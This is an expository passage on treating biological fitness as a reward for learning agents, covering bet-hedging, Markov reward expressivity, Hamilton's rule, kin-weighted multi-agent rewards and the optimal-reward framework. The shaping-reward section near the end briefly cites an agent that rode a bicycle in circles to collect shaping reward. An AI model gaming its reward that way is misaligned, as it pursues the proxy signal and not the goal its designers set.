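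*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* examines a lineage that divides its young between two habitats. The better habitat gives growth of 1.2 in two years out of three and 0.7 otherwise, while the safe one gives 0.98 every year. Expected growth is highest when all the young go to the better habitat, but the geometric mean is highest when about 80% do. The geometric mean changes little near that maximum, so a lineage can often reduce fluctuations considerably while giving up little growth. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) finds strategies that reduce fluctuations with almost no loss of average growth, and concludes that average growth alone may not predict what evolves in finite populations.

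The timing of bad years also matters. If wet years tend to follow wet years, the lineage's state must include last year's weather. With a 90% chance that a wet year follows a wet year, the best share of W after a wet year is about 94%, provided the seeds can respond to last year's weather. Bacteria that divide one after another face a related choice about how quickly to diversify. *Courting disaster* found in simulations that immediate diversification did best when disasters struck wide areas and one disaster gave little indication of when the next would come. Slow, random switching did better only when disasters were strongly correlated in time.

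### When payoffs depend on what others do

Weather does not change in response to the plants, but competitors do respond to one another. Suppose voles compete in pairs for burrows. Each vole leaves 3 offspring anyway, and a burrow is worth 2 more. Some voles always fight, and when two fighters meet, injuries reduce them to an average of 2 offspring each. Others always yield to a fighter, and two yielders have an even chance of getting the burrow. If x is the share of fighters in the population, the expected numbers of offspring are:

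- for a fighter, 5 − 3x
- for a yielder, 4 − x

When one vole in ten fights, fighters leave 4.7 offspring and yielders 3.9, so fighting spreads. When nine in ten fight, fighters leave 2.3 and yielders 3.1, so yielding spreads. Fighters and yielders do equally well when half the population fights. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because the fitness of a behaviour depends on how common it is.

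A reward of 1 per offspring still ranks fighting and yielding correctly in any given population. The decision problem changes, though, because the same action has different consequences once the other voles have changed. A vole that can learn might keep up. But a reward for winning fights would keep encouraging voles to fight after fighting had become the worse choice.

Selection does not maximise average offspring here either. In a population of yielders, voles average 4 offspring each. Once fighters make up half the population, the average is 3.5. Fighters spread because they have more offspring than the voles around them, even though all the voles end up with fewer than before.

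With three types, there may be no ranking that holds across populations. Suppose aggressive males drive out males that guard their mates, guarding males keep out males that sneak in to mate, and sneaking males do well against aggressive ones, whose territories are too large to watch. Each type can then invade a population made up of one of the others. This circle violates the axiom of transitivity, so no fixed set of numbers, one for each type, can ensure that the type with the higher number always wins. Every male still has an expected number of offspring in a population with given shares of each type.

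This limits what a reward based on relative fitness can do. A vole rewarded for its share of the next generation would gain by having more young, but also by killing its neighbours' young. Killing them would barely change its share in a large population, but might change it a lot in a group of ten. The number of voles counted as competitors would therefore affect what the agent learns.

### Which theorems apply to fitness

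The coin flip is one of several goals that a Markov reward cannot express. Whether a goal counts as expressible depends on what the reward must achieve. Skalse and Abate note that for any non-random policy that depends only on the present state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They require more, that the reward rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated world. Fitness needs this stricter standard too, because selection acts on whatever types a population contains, and the best possible type may not be among them.

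In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. They also wrote algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found some that no Markov reward captures under nearly every condition, so the failures do not come only from contrived cases.

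Abel and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, so their theorem does not cover the coin flip directly. It does apply if we treat two sister seeds as parts of one policy. The pair does best when one seed plays W and the other D, which leaves 4.2 offspring every year. A pair that plays the same action leaves 8 in one kind of year and 0.4 in the other. This is the same problem as that of the vole that must feed in different places in the morning and the evening. A reward that depends only on each seed's own action cannot rank both mixed pairs above both matched pairs, but a reward can do so if the second seed observes what the first one did.

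They also show that a designer who does not know which environment the agent will live in may have no single reward that expresses a goal in all the possible environments, even if each environment has a reward that expresses it. This matters for fitness whenever the right reward depends on conditions the agent cannot observe, such as the growth rate of its population or how far its relatives have dispersed.

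Skalse and Abate's main theorem is that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. Borgstede's measure meets this condition because it sums the classes of offspring, weighting each by its reproductive value. Geometric mean fitness does not meet it. Let J₁ be a plant's expected offspring if the year is wet and J₂ its expected offspring if the year is dry. Over one year of each kind, the lineage grows by a factor of J₁ × J₂, which is largest for the coin flip. Any weighted sum of J₁ and J₂ is largest for W or for D, or is the same for every policy.

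They also prove a theorem about risk. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward can have a return that equals the logarithm of another reward's return for every conceivable sequence of events. This rules out a Markov reward whose total is the logarithm of an animal's lifetime offspring. It doesn't rule out the lineage's reward, because a lineage's size is a product of yearly factors, so its logarithm is a sum of yearly terms.

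Their third class contains goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. Fitness depends on births and deaths that actually happen, so this class matters less here.

### Is one number enough for an animal?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that a single reward cannot represent the goals of living things. The 2025 version of their paper relied mainly on the practical advantages of learning with several objectives, and suggested that patterns of brain activity serving different objectives might compete. The 2026 revision claims, more precisely, that two of the axioms in Bowling and colleagues' theorem fail for biological agents.

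The first is completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes be comparable. Hamidi and Deacon hold that an organism's ultimate goal is to meet the minimal criterion of surviving to replicate, and that there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers meet it better. They conclude that no single number can represent this goal.

However, a reward function only has to rank the things one agent might do, so it doesn't need to compare grass with grasshoppers. A pass-or-fail test is also a complete ranking, with two levels and many ties, and a reward of 1 for passing expresses it. Circular competition, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, gives better support for the claim that evolution has no overall ranking, though it violates transitivity rather than completeness.

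Hamidi and Deacon also challenge independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their order unchanged. They point out that bodily variables have lethal limits, so an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose a vole's budget is a 6% risk of death per day. The meadow offers two portions of food at a 10% risk, and the hedge offers one portion at 2%. Going to the meadow every day exceeds the budget, so the hedge ranks higher. If each option is mixed half and half with the hedge, the meadow mixture carries a 6% risk, which the budget allows, and yields 1.5 portions on average. The hedge mixed with itself still yields 1, so the order reverses. The best policy is to choose between the meadow and the hedge at random each day, with equal probability. Bowling and colleagues agree that goals with such constraints can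 violate independence.

The best reply is that selection does not impose such a budget. A lethal limit is part of the animal's state, because a vole whose fat runs out dies and earns no more reward. Maximising an ordinary reward for offspring therefore already reflects the limit, and it favours more risk for a hungry vole than for a well-fed one, whereas a fixed budget would treat them alike. Hamidi and Deacon themselves accept that a fixed formula can combine several bodily drives into one number, and that changes in the drives' relative importance can be included in the state.

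Shared weather supports their conclusion more strongly than the risk budget does. W and D are equally good under geometric mean fitness, so the independence axiom implies that a mixture of them is as good as either. But the coin flip is far better than both. The axiom holds again if the outcomes belong to the whole lineage, because mixing helps only when relatives flip separate coins. If the lineage flips a single coin each year and all its plants follow the result, it multiplies by 4 or by 0.2, and its long-run factor is 0.89, the same as for W or D.

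Bowling and colleagues use a similar repair for an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, its best choice is the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total always 1. No Markov reward produces this policy if the agent's state omits the first reward, but one does if the state includes it. For seeds, the missing information is what their relatives are doing, which they usually cannot observe.

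Miura (2023) makes a more general case for several objectives. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* proves that a reward consisting of several numbers can characterise every set of non-random policies, apart from degenerate cases, whereas a single number can characterise only some of them. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra range means violating at least one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* treats that as a reason to examine the axioms more closely, since a single reward excludes any goal whose parts have no common measure. This objection has little force when the goal is an animal's expected number of offspring, because food, safety and mating all affect that number.

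Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence from brains and simulations. Individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of the world, although many researchers had thought they broadcast a single error signal for reward. In complex, changing simulated environments, agents built from several competing parts have outperformed agents with a single reward. These findings are about how animals learn, and an animal could learn from many separate signals even if one number described its fitness perfectly. The separate signals might well make it fitter by helping it learn faster.

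## Rewards that count shared genes

A reward that counts only an animal's own offspring gives it nothing for helping a sister raise hers. Yet many animals help their relatives, and some, such as worker termites, never breed. Selection can favour such help because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Two groups of researchers have written rewards that count those copies.

### Hamilton's rule

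Suppose a gene makes a vole call out when it sees a hawk. Calling attracts the hawk's attention, so the caller has an average of 1 fewer future offspring, but her full sisters have an average of 3 more between them. If the gene is rare, each sister has an even chance of carrying it too, so an extra offspring for a sister counts half as much towards spreading the gene as an extra offspring for the caller. The sisters' 3 extra offspring therefore count as 1.5, which is more than the 1 the caller loses, so the gene spreads.

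The biologist William Hamilton published the general condition in 1964:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is the relatedness between helper and relative, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) derives the rule by asking why carriers of a gene might have more offspring than other animals. One possible reason is that the gene helps its carrier, and another is that carriers tend to live among other carriers, who help them. The association between carrying the gene and having offspring is therefore −c + rb, where −c is the effect of the animal's own behaviour and rb is the effect of its partner's behaviour. Calling voles can have more young than silent ones even though each would have had more by keeping quiet. Selection then favours calling, although a vole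 that calls does not look designed to maximise her own offspring.

Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure of what an animal looks designed to maximise. It counts the animal's effects on its relatives and leaves out the effects that others have on the animal's own offspring. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* contrasts this with neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts all of an animal's own offspring, including those it had because others helped. The two measures usually predict the same evolution, but an animal can in principle control its inclusive fitness, not how much help it gets.

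Subtracting the offspring an animal has because of others' help prevents that help from being counted twice. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) discusses a gene that makes animals give up c offspring so that their full siblings have b more. If c is 1 and b is 1.5, a carrier loses 1 offspring and gains an average of 0.75 through help from siblings that also carry the gene. This leaves it with a net loss of 0.25, so the gene declines. Also crediting the carrier with 0.75 for the help it gives would bring the total to +0.5 and lead to the wrong prediction that the gene spreads.

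### Paying an agent for living copies of its genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, reward simulated agents for the number of copies of their genes in the population. They call the method Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, and they intend it to replace the slow process by which selection adjusts animals' reward functions over generations. Each agent has a list of genes, and the kinship of agents i and j is the share of positions at which the two lists match:

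k(i, j) = matching genes / all genes

At each step, a living agent receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself. An agent with one living clone and two living relatives that each share half its genes receives 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. When it dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted total of the same sum over all later steps. A simulator can calculate this final reward, but no animal could receive it.

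Directly calculating the final reward an agent receives when it dies would be slow. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with a discount factor of 0.9, the simulator would have to run 88 steps past each death to get this reward within 0.1 of its true value. Abrantes and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Evolutionary Value-Decomposition Networks, or E-VDN. A neural network estimates the value of each action from what an agent observes. An earlier algorithm for teams added up the members' estimates to get a value for the team. For each agent, E-VDN instead averages the estimates of all living agents, weighted by their kinship with that agent, and training adjusts this average after every step. When an agent dies, the average over its surviving relatives serves as its final reward. If no relatives survive, the final reward is 0.

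This shortcut works well for clones, who all count the same gene copies, but it can be very inaccurate for partial relatives. For example, if the only survivor shares half of the dead agent's genes and has no offspring, the formula uses the survivor's whole value, which is twice what the definition of the final reward requires.

The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must eat one unit of food per step. They can attack neighbours and take half the food of any they kill. They are fertile from age 5 to age 40 and die by about 50. In the asexual version, five founders each carry a different single gene and produce exact copies of themselves, so kinship is always 0 or 1. In the sexual version, agents have 32 genes and newborns get half their genes from each parent, which allows 33 degrees of kinship.

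In the asexual world, the agents' behaviour passed through four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack any other founder they met. Next they gathered enough food to reproduce, and families grew so crowded that relatives often killed one another. In the third stage they spared their relatives, and life spans reached their maximum. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on some of their food. Life spans fell and the population grew. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, that family shrank, so the cannibalism increased the number of gene copies.

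These stages appeared most steadily in training with a substitute reward, which gave agents faster feedback by rewarding them for the food their relatives collected. The original reward also produced them, but less steadily.

Abrantes and colleagues used the original reward to compare E-VDN with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries many random versions of a network and shifts towards those that score well. When each method had 20 processors, E-VDN produced larger populations, longer lives and more births. Population size alone is weak evidence of fitness, since a type can spread while lowering the average number of offspring, as the fighting voles did. A direct contest gave better evidence. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the E-VDN families quickly drove the others to extinction.

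However, CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which several populations learn at once. Its agents had settled into a line that swept diagonally across the map, which worked well only when no other family was present. The researchers did not run it in the sexual world, where E-VDN agents trained on the food-based reward became better at preserving the founders' genes and seem to have learned to meet mates in one part of the map.

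The genes in these worlds do not affect behaviour. The simulator uses them only to determine which agents to count, so all improvement comes from learning. The experiments show that agents can learn from a reward for gene copies, at least in a small world, but they do not show selection producing the same behaviour. The reward also adds up expected copies, so it has the weakness described earlier when a bad year hits a whole lineage. The researchers suggest replacing this reward with the logarithm of the growth in copies from one step to the next.

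### Weighting payoffs by genetic similarity

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, start from each agent's own payoff and add the payoffs of others. The weight h is the share of genes that match, the same quantity as kinship above:

inclusive reward of i = own payoff + sum over others j of h(i, j) × payoff of j

They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can give up c points to give the other b points. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, but a player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players share three of their four genes, cooperating takes 1 point from a player and adds 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 through its partner, so both do best to cooperate. An agent gains by cooperating when hb > c, where h is the fraction of genes it shares with its partner.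 This looks like Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played against all 64, including itself. Agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes, and they learned a separate response to each opponent using only the current round's reward. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. Because the inclusive reward makes cooperation the better choice exactly when hb > c, this result confirms that the agents learned the behavior it rewards, but it is not independent evidence for Hamilton's rule.

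In the second experiment, each agent responded the same way to everyone. The agents formed eight communities of eight, each with its own three-gene genotype, and were more likely to be linked to members of their own community. This represents limited dispersal, in which animals settle near where they were born and therefore meet relatives often. Agents cooperated more when links between communities were rarer and when b was larger relative to c. Some cooperated even without the inclusive reward, so kinship does not explain all the cooperation.

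Limited dispersal also keeps relatives close enough to compete with each other, an effect the network leaves out. Wild and West describe a model in which young animals compete for a fixed number of places in their group. If all the others stay at home, selection favours leaving as long as the risk of dying on the way is lower than the animal's relatedness to its group, because leaving frees a place for a relative. They also report simulations in which less mixing between groups made cooperation harder to evolve, because helpers competed with the relatives they helped. Agents on the network are never born and never compete for a place, so the experiment could not detect this effect.

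Rosseau and colleagues also propose three rewards for a richer world in which agents would search for food, fight and reproduce. They have not tested these rewards.

- The longevity reward pays for each different genotype alive at a step, weighted by similarity. A second copy of the same genotype adds nothing.
- The replication reward pays for each birth and subtracts for each death, again weighted by similarity. Without discounting, a relative that is born and dies within the period adds nothing overall.
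- The combined reward pays for every living agent, weighted by similarity. It is the step-by-step reward that Abrantes and colleagues used.

They hope that rewards based on shared genes will produce alliances that do not divide agents into teams. For example, type A might share 60% of its genes with each of types B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that helping another agent increases the helper's reward only when they share more than 50% of their genes, A would have reason to help both B and C, while B and C would be enemies.

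### Why similarity is not relatedness

The population of 64 shows a problem with using similarity as the weight. Suppose b = 2, c = 1, and a partner shares four of an agent's six genes. Its similarity is 2/3, so helping it is worth 1.33. This exceeds the cost of 1, so the reward favours helping.

If offspring are exact copies of their parents, helping makes one of the helper's gene variants more numerous but reduces its share of the population. Half of the population carries the variant, since each combination of genes occurs once. The helper loses 1 offspring, which would have carried the variant. The partner gains 2, each with an average chance of 2/3 of carrying it, so the variant gains 1.33 − 1 = 0.33 copies. But the population grows by 1, so the variant would have had to gain 0.5 copies to keep its share.

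If h̄ is the average similarity in the population, the helper's variants increase their share only if

hb − c > h̄(b − c)

This rearranges to Hamilton's rule, Rb > c, with

R = (h − h̄) / (1 − h̄)

*The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the same formula for relatedness. In the population of 64, h̄ is 1/2, so the partner's relatedness is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3. Helping is then worth 0.67, less than the helper gives up.

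| Genes shared, out of 6 | Number of agents | Value of helping by similarity | Value of helping by relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the agent itself) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.00 |

At a cost of 1, similarity recommends helping 21 other agents and relatedness recommends helping only 6.

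Biologists differ slightly over how to calculate the average. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, set relatedness to 0 for a random member of the population, who in a finite population may be the animal itself. This gives the average of 1/2 used here. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* compares two different random members, which lowers the average to 31/63 and raises the value of helping from 0.67 to 0.69, still not enough to justify its cost. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, criticise much of the theory but define relatedness as the covariance between partners' genes divided by the variance of the gene in the population, so it too is 0 when partners resemble each other no more than chance would predict.

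Similarity also depends on genes that cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the agents have 94 more genes, and every agent carries the same variants of them. The partner then shares 98 of 100 genes, so its similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.98. The average similarity rises to 0.97, but relatedness is still 1/3. Members of a real species have identical variants of most genes, so a reward based on raw similarity would make them treat strangers almost as well as siblings.

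The limited-dispersal experiment has the same flaw. If its communities mixed completely, an agent's neighbours would have an average similarity to it of about 0.49, so the reward would favour cooperating with everyone once b was slightly more than twice c. But relatedness in the biological sense would be about zero, so no benefit would be large enough to favour cooperation.

Relatedness can also be negative. An agent's relatedness to a partner that shares one gene in six is −2/3. If the agent gives up 1 offspring to prevent the partner from having 2, the agent's gene variants increase their share of the population, so selection can favour the harm. A reward weighted by similarity never favours giving up offspring to harm a partner, because the weight cannot fall below zero.

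Similarity is the right weight if the designer wants to maximise the number of copies and the population has room to grow. In a full population, each additional offspring displaces another individual, whose similarity to the helper is h̄ on average. Similarity can still be the right weight there if the reward counts every living agent, because the helper's own reward then includes the loss. The reward of Abrantes and colleagues can capture this displacement if the agents learn consequences that may be slow and far away. The rewards in the two-player game cannot, because they cover only the two players' payoffs.

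### Do organisms maximise inclusive fitness?

Hamilton's rule concerns which genes spread. Some biologists, including Alan Grafen, also claim that selection leads organisms to act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness would then be the obvious reward for representing what organisms are adapted to do. Gardner defends this claim as an account of what adaptations are for, without assuming that organisms maximise inclusive fitness perfectly. In *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013), Stuart West and Gardner argue that critics have offered no equally valid account of what organisms should appear designed to maximise. They also stress relatedness through common ancestry, because selection then favours the same effects across the whole genome, which allows adaptations that need many genes.

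Allen and colleagues reject any universal principle of this kind. Their main objection is that inclusive fitness requires additivity, meaning that an animal's number of offspring can be divided into separate amounts, each caused by one individual's actions. If a queen can breed only when several groups of workers cooperate, there is no fact about how many of her offspring each worker caused.

An agent rewarded for inclusive fitness can fail to adopt a behavior that natural selection favors. For example, suppose that if one of two vole sisters digs a burrow alone, she loses 1 offspring and her sister gains 1. If both dig, the burrow is much safer and each gains 2. Their relatedness is 1/2, so digging alone changes a vole's inclusive fitness by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and such an agent would not start. But a rare gene that makes its carriers always dig would spread. Half the time a carrier's sister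 also has the gene and each gains 2, and otherwise the carrier loses 1, so carriers gain 0.5 on average.

A gene with a small effect does not spread. If its carriers dig only a tenth of the time, they rarely dig together, and they lose 0.04 offspring on average. Inclusive fitness therefore correctly predicts the fate of small changes but not of the large one.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, builds his compromise on this difference. He agrees with the critics that additivity is unlikely to hold exactly, and quotes Grafen's admission that it is not generally realistic. But if complex adaptations are built up through many small changes, as Hamilton believed, inclusive fitness is approximately valid for each change. It can then provide a constant standard of improvement while selection shifts between acting on an animal's own breeding and on its help to relatives. Birch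 doubts that selection reliably brings organisms to maximum inclusive fitness, and thinks this should be tested in each population. The compromise is convincing for gradual evolution, but it gives less support to using inclusive fitness as a reward, since a learning agent can switch from never digging to always digging in one step.

Other biologists defend the theory by estimating b and c statistically from the numbers of offspring that animals have. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, note that this makes Hamilton's rule correct even without additivity. Allen and colleagues reply that such estimates can misrepresent the causes. In one of their examples, jealous animals seek out and attack very successful ones, and each attack reduces the victim's offspring from 5 to 4 and the attacker's from 1 to 0. The victims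 still do better than average, so the attacks count as costly help in the statistics. Birch accepts that the statistical rule neither predicts evolution nor identifies causes, but finds it useful for sorting explanations. A reward function with weights estimated this way could reward agents for attacking.

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, proposed a different quantity, which Wild and West call folk inclusive fitness. It does not subtract the help an animal receives. Wild and West recount the reason: a termite queen cannot breed without workers, so removing every effect of others would leave her with no inclusive fitness. Wild and West answer that Hamilton's definition removes only help that differs from the population average, and they object that folk inclusive fitness counts the same offspring twice. Fromhage and Jennions correct for this by asking how the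 total would change if only the animal in question acted differently. Wild and West show, in an example about dispersal, that this correction leads back to the effect on inclusive fitness.

A learning agent makes this correction automatically when it chooses between its own actions. The reward for living gene copies also counts relatives that the agent never helped, but their number is the same whichever action it takes, so they do not affect its choice. Double counting returns if a designer compares the total rewards of populations. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and a weight of 1/2, two sisters who help each other receive an inclusive reward of 0.75 each, and two who do not help receive 0. The designer would choose helping, although for each sister the cost of 1 exceeds the weighted benefit of 0.75.

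### Information that animals lack

Both implementations depend on a simulator that knows every agent's genes. Abrantes and colleagues give each agent's network the agent's kinship with the agents it can see. They describe the reward as coming from "God", so it is possible only in a simulation. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiments do not see genes directly, but their rewards include the opponent's payoff multiplied by similarity, so they can learn whom to help from the reward alone.

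A vole cannot know her neighbours' genes, how many young they will have, or the average genetic similarity of the population, which is also needed to calculate relatedness. Selection can still make her help relatives by giving her a motive that depends on things she can detect. For example, she might care for any pup in her nest, because pups in her ancestors' nests were usually kin. She would care for a stranger's pup just as readily if an experimenter put it there.

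## Why rewarding fitness directly can lower fitness

An animal rewarded for every birth, or for every living copy of its genes, would still have to learn from that reward. The reward might rank its possible ways of life correctly, but if the animal learned too slowly or drew the wrong lessons, it could leave fewer offspring than an animal rewarded for something else. Singh and colleagues produced this result in simulations published in 2009 and 2010, and they defined the reward that suits a given learner best.

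### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues separate the number that evaluates a life from the number that guides it. The fitness function F gives a score to a whole life history h, for example the number of young born. The reward function r is what the agent learns from while it is alive. Given a learning agent A, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

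r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h)

The average covers the environments A might be born into and the lives it might lead there when it learns from r.

Finding r* takes two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent learns by looking for behaviour that earns reward in its environment. The outer search compares reward functions by the fitness of the agents that learned from them. For example, a designer might simulate a thousand voles that receive a reward of 1 per birth and another thousand that also receive 0.1 per meal. If the first group averages 0.5 young and the second 1.5, the second reward function is better, regardless of how much reward each group collected.

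Natural selection plays the role of the outer search. It can build in facts that hold in every environment, such as that seeds are food, while each vole learns where the seeds are in its own meadow.

The optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, because it is defined as the best reward in R, and R must include the fitness-based reward. This would be true even if the two always tied, so only experiments can show whether the optimal reward does better.

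### Foraging for hidden worms

In these experiments, an agent's fitness is the amount of food it eats in a life of fixed length, with food standing in for offspring. In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird sees it only when on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

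Singh and colleagues searched through rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently. They averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

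The fitness-based agent gets stuck because it always follows the best plan according to its model of the world, which it builds by counting what has followed each action in each state. It also treats its current observation as the complete state, so it cannot take into account where it has just eaten.

Until the bird finds its first worm, its model predicts no reward from any plan, so it moves at random. Suppose it then eats a worm in the top corridor. Its model now contains one place where worms occur, so the bird plans to go back. But the next worm is in another corridor and remains there until the bird eats it, so the top corridor stays empty for as long as the bird keeps returning. Each wasted visit lowers the estimated chance of a worm there, but never to zero, and the model predicts no worms in the corridors where the bird has not found one.

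The reward for neglected actions is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. It is 0 for an action taken one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The bird's model is just as wrong as before, but with this reward the bird keeps exploring all three corridors. Without the small reward for eating, it would still eat only by accident.

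### Opening boxes and drinking water

In a second experiment, two boxes stood in different corners of a six-by-six grid. A closed box always contained food. Once the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. In one version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best rewards for that version were:

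| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward found | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other state | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 more for having just opened a box than for being in any other state. The agent therefore practises finding and opening boxes during the first half of its life, even though this brings no food, and can feed efficiently as soon as food appears. Under the fitness-based reward, every step of the first half earns −0.01 whatever the agent does, so it has to learn about the boxes after food appears.

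The best reward also did better than the fitness-based reward when the boxes held food from the start. Agents that learned from it ran back and forth between the boxes, because walking to the other box took less time than waiting for the first one to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but often failed to stop and eat.

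The fitness-based reward in the table includes a small penalty for hunger. Because all lives are equally long, the penalty doesn't change which life gets the most reward, but it helps the agent learn. The agent starts by estimating the value of every action as close to zero. Each hungry step lowers the estimate for the action just tried, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward of 0 for hungry steps doesn't have this effect, and agents given it did much worse.

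In an earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised fitness and drinking did not, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone. A difference of 0.04 worked best. When the difference was much larger, agents avoided thirst so carefully that they ate too little.

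An agent rewarded only for food can eventually learn that water leads to food. With the thirst penalty, each agent doesn't have to discover this for itself and can spend its life learning where the water is.

### Limits of the learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agents' limits. They tested this most directly by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the same three corridors, but the bird could always see the worm. A bird that looks three steps ahead and stands six steps from the worm predicts zero reward for every action, so it moves at random.

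The best reward was found separately for each planning depth, and it again combined a reward for eating with one for neglected actions. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. From depth 8, the bird could plan a path to the worm from any square, and no reward did better than rewarding eating alone.

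Sorg and colleagues then hid the worm again and found that giving the agent a memory helped more than changing its reward. Over runs of 200,000 steps, the agent with the best reward ate 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that instead kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal ate 0.115.

Agents with other limits needed different rewards. In one world, a dark room lay on the shortest route to the food, and the agent could not tell the room's two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and coming back out the way it came, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other side. The best reward penalised places where the agent's predictions had been wrong and gave a small reward for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and close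 to the best possible rate of 0.0903.

A reward fitted to one world might fail in another, so Sorg and colleagues also tested this reward in a world where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. It raised the rate of eating from 0.034 to 0.078, compared with 0.081 for the best reward found in the windy world. The two worlds were similar, however, and in both, an agent did better by avoiding a place it could not predict.

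The same pattern appeared in an existing standard test problem, in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip passes a certain height. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip sped up learning except when the agent's estimates were coarsest.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If such an agent maximised a reward for fitness, it would achieve the highest possible expected fitness. However, in an unfamiliar environment the agent would need both unlimited computing power and accurate expectations about what it might find, such as how likely a berry is to be poisonous.

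### Shaping rewards

Designers often add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for progress towards a goal. An agent may pursue these rewards instead of the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle, which rode in circles to collect its shaping reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

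γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the burrow has potential 0, the path 1 and the meadow 2, and γ is 0.9. A vole that walks from the burrow to the path receives 0.9, and if it turns back it receives −1. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and the round trip adds up to zero. Over an endless life, all the potentials cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The shaping reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

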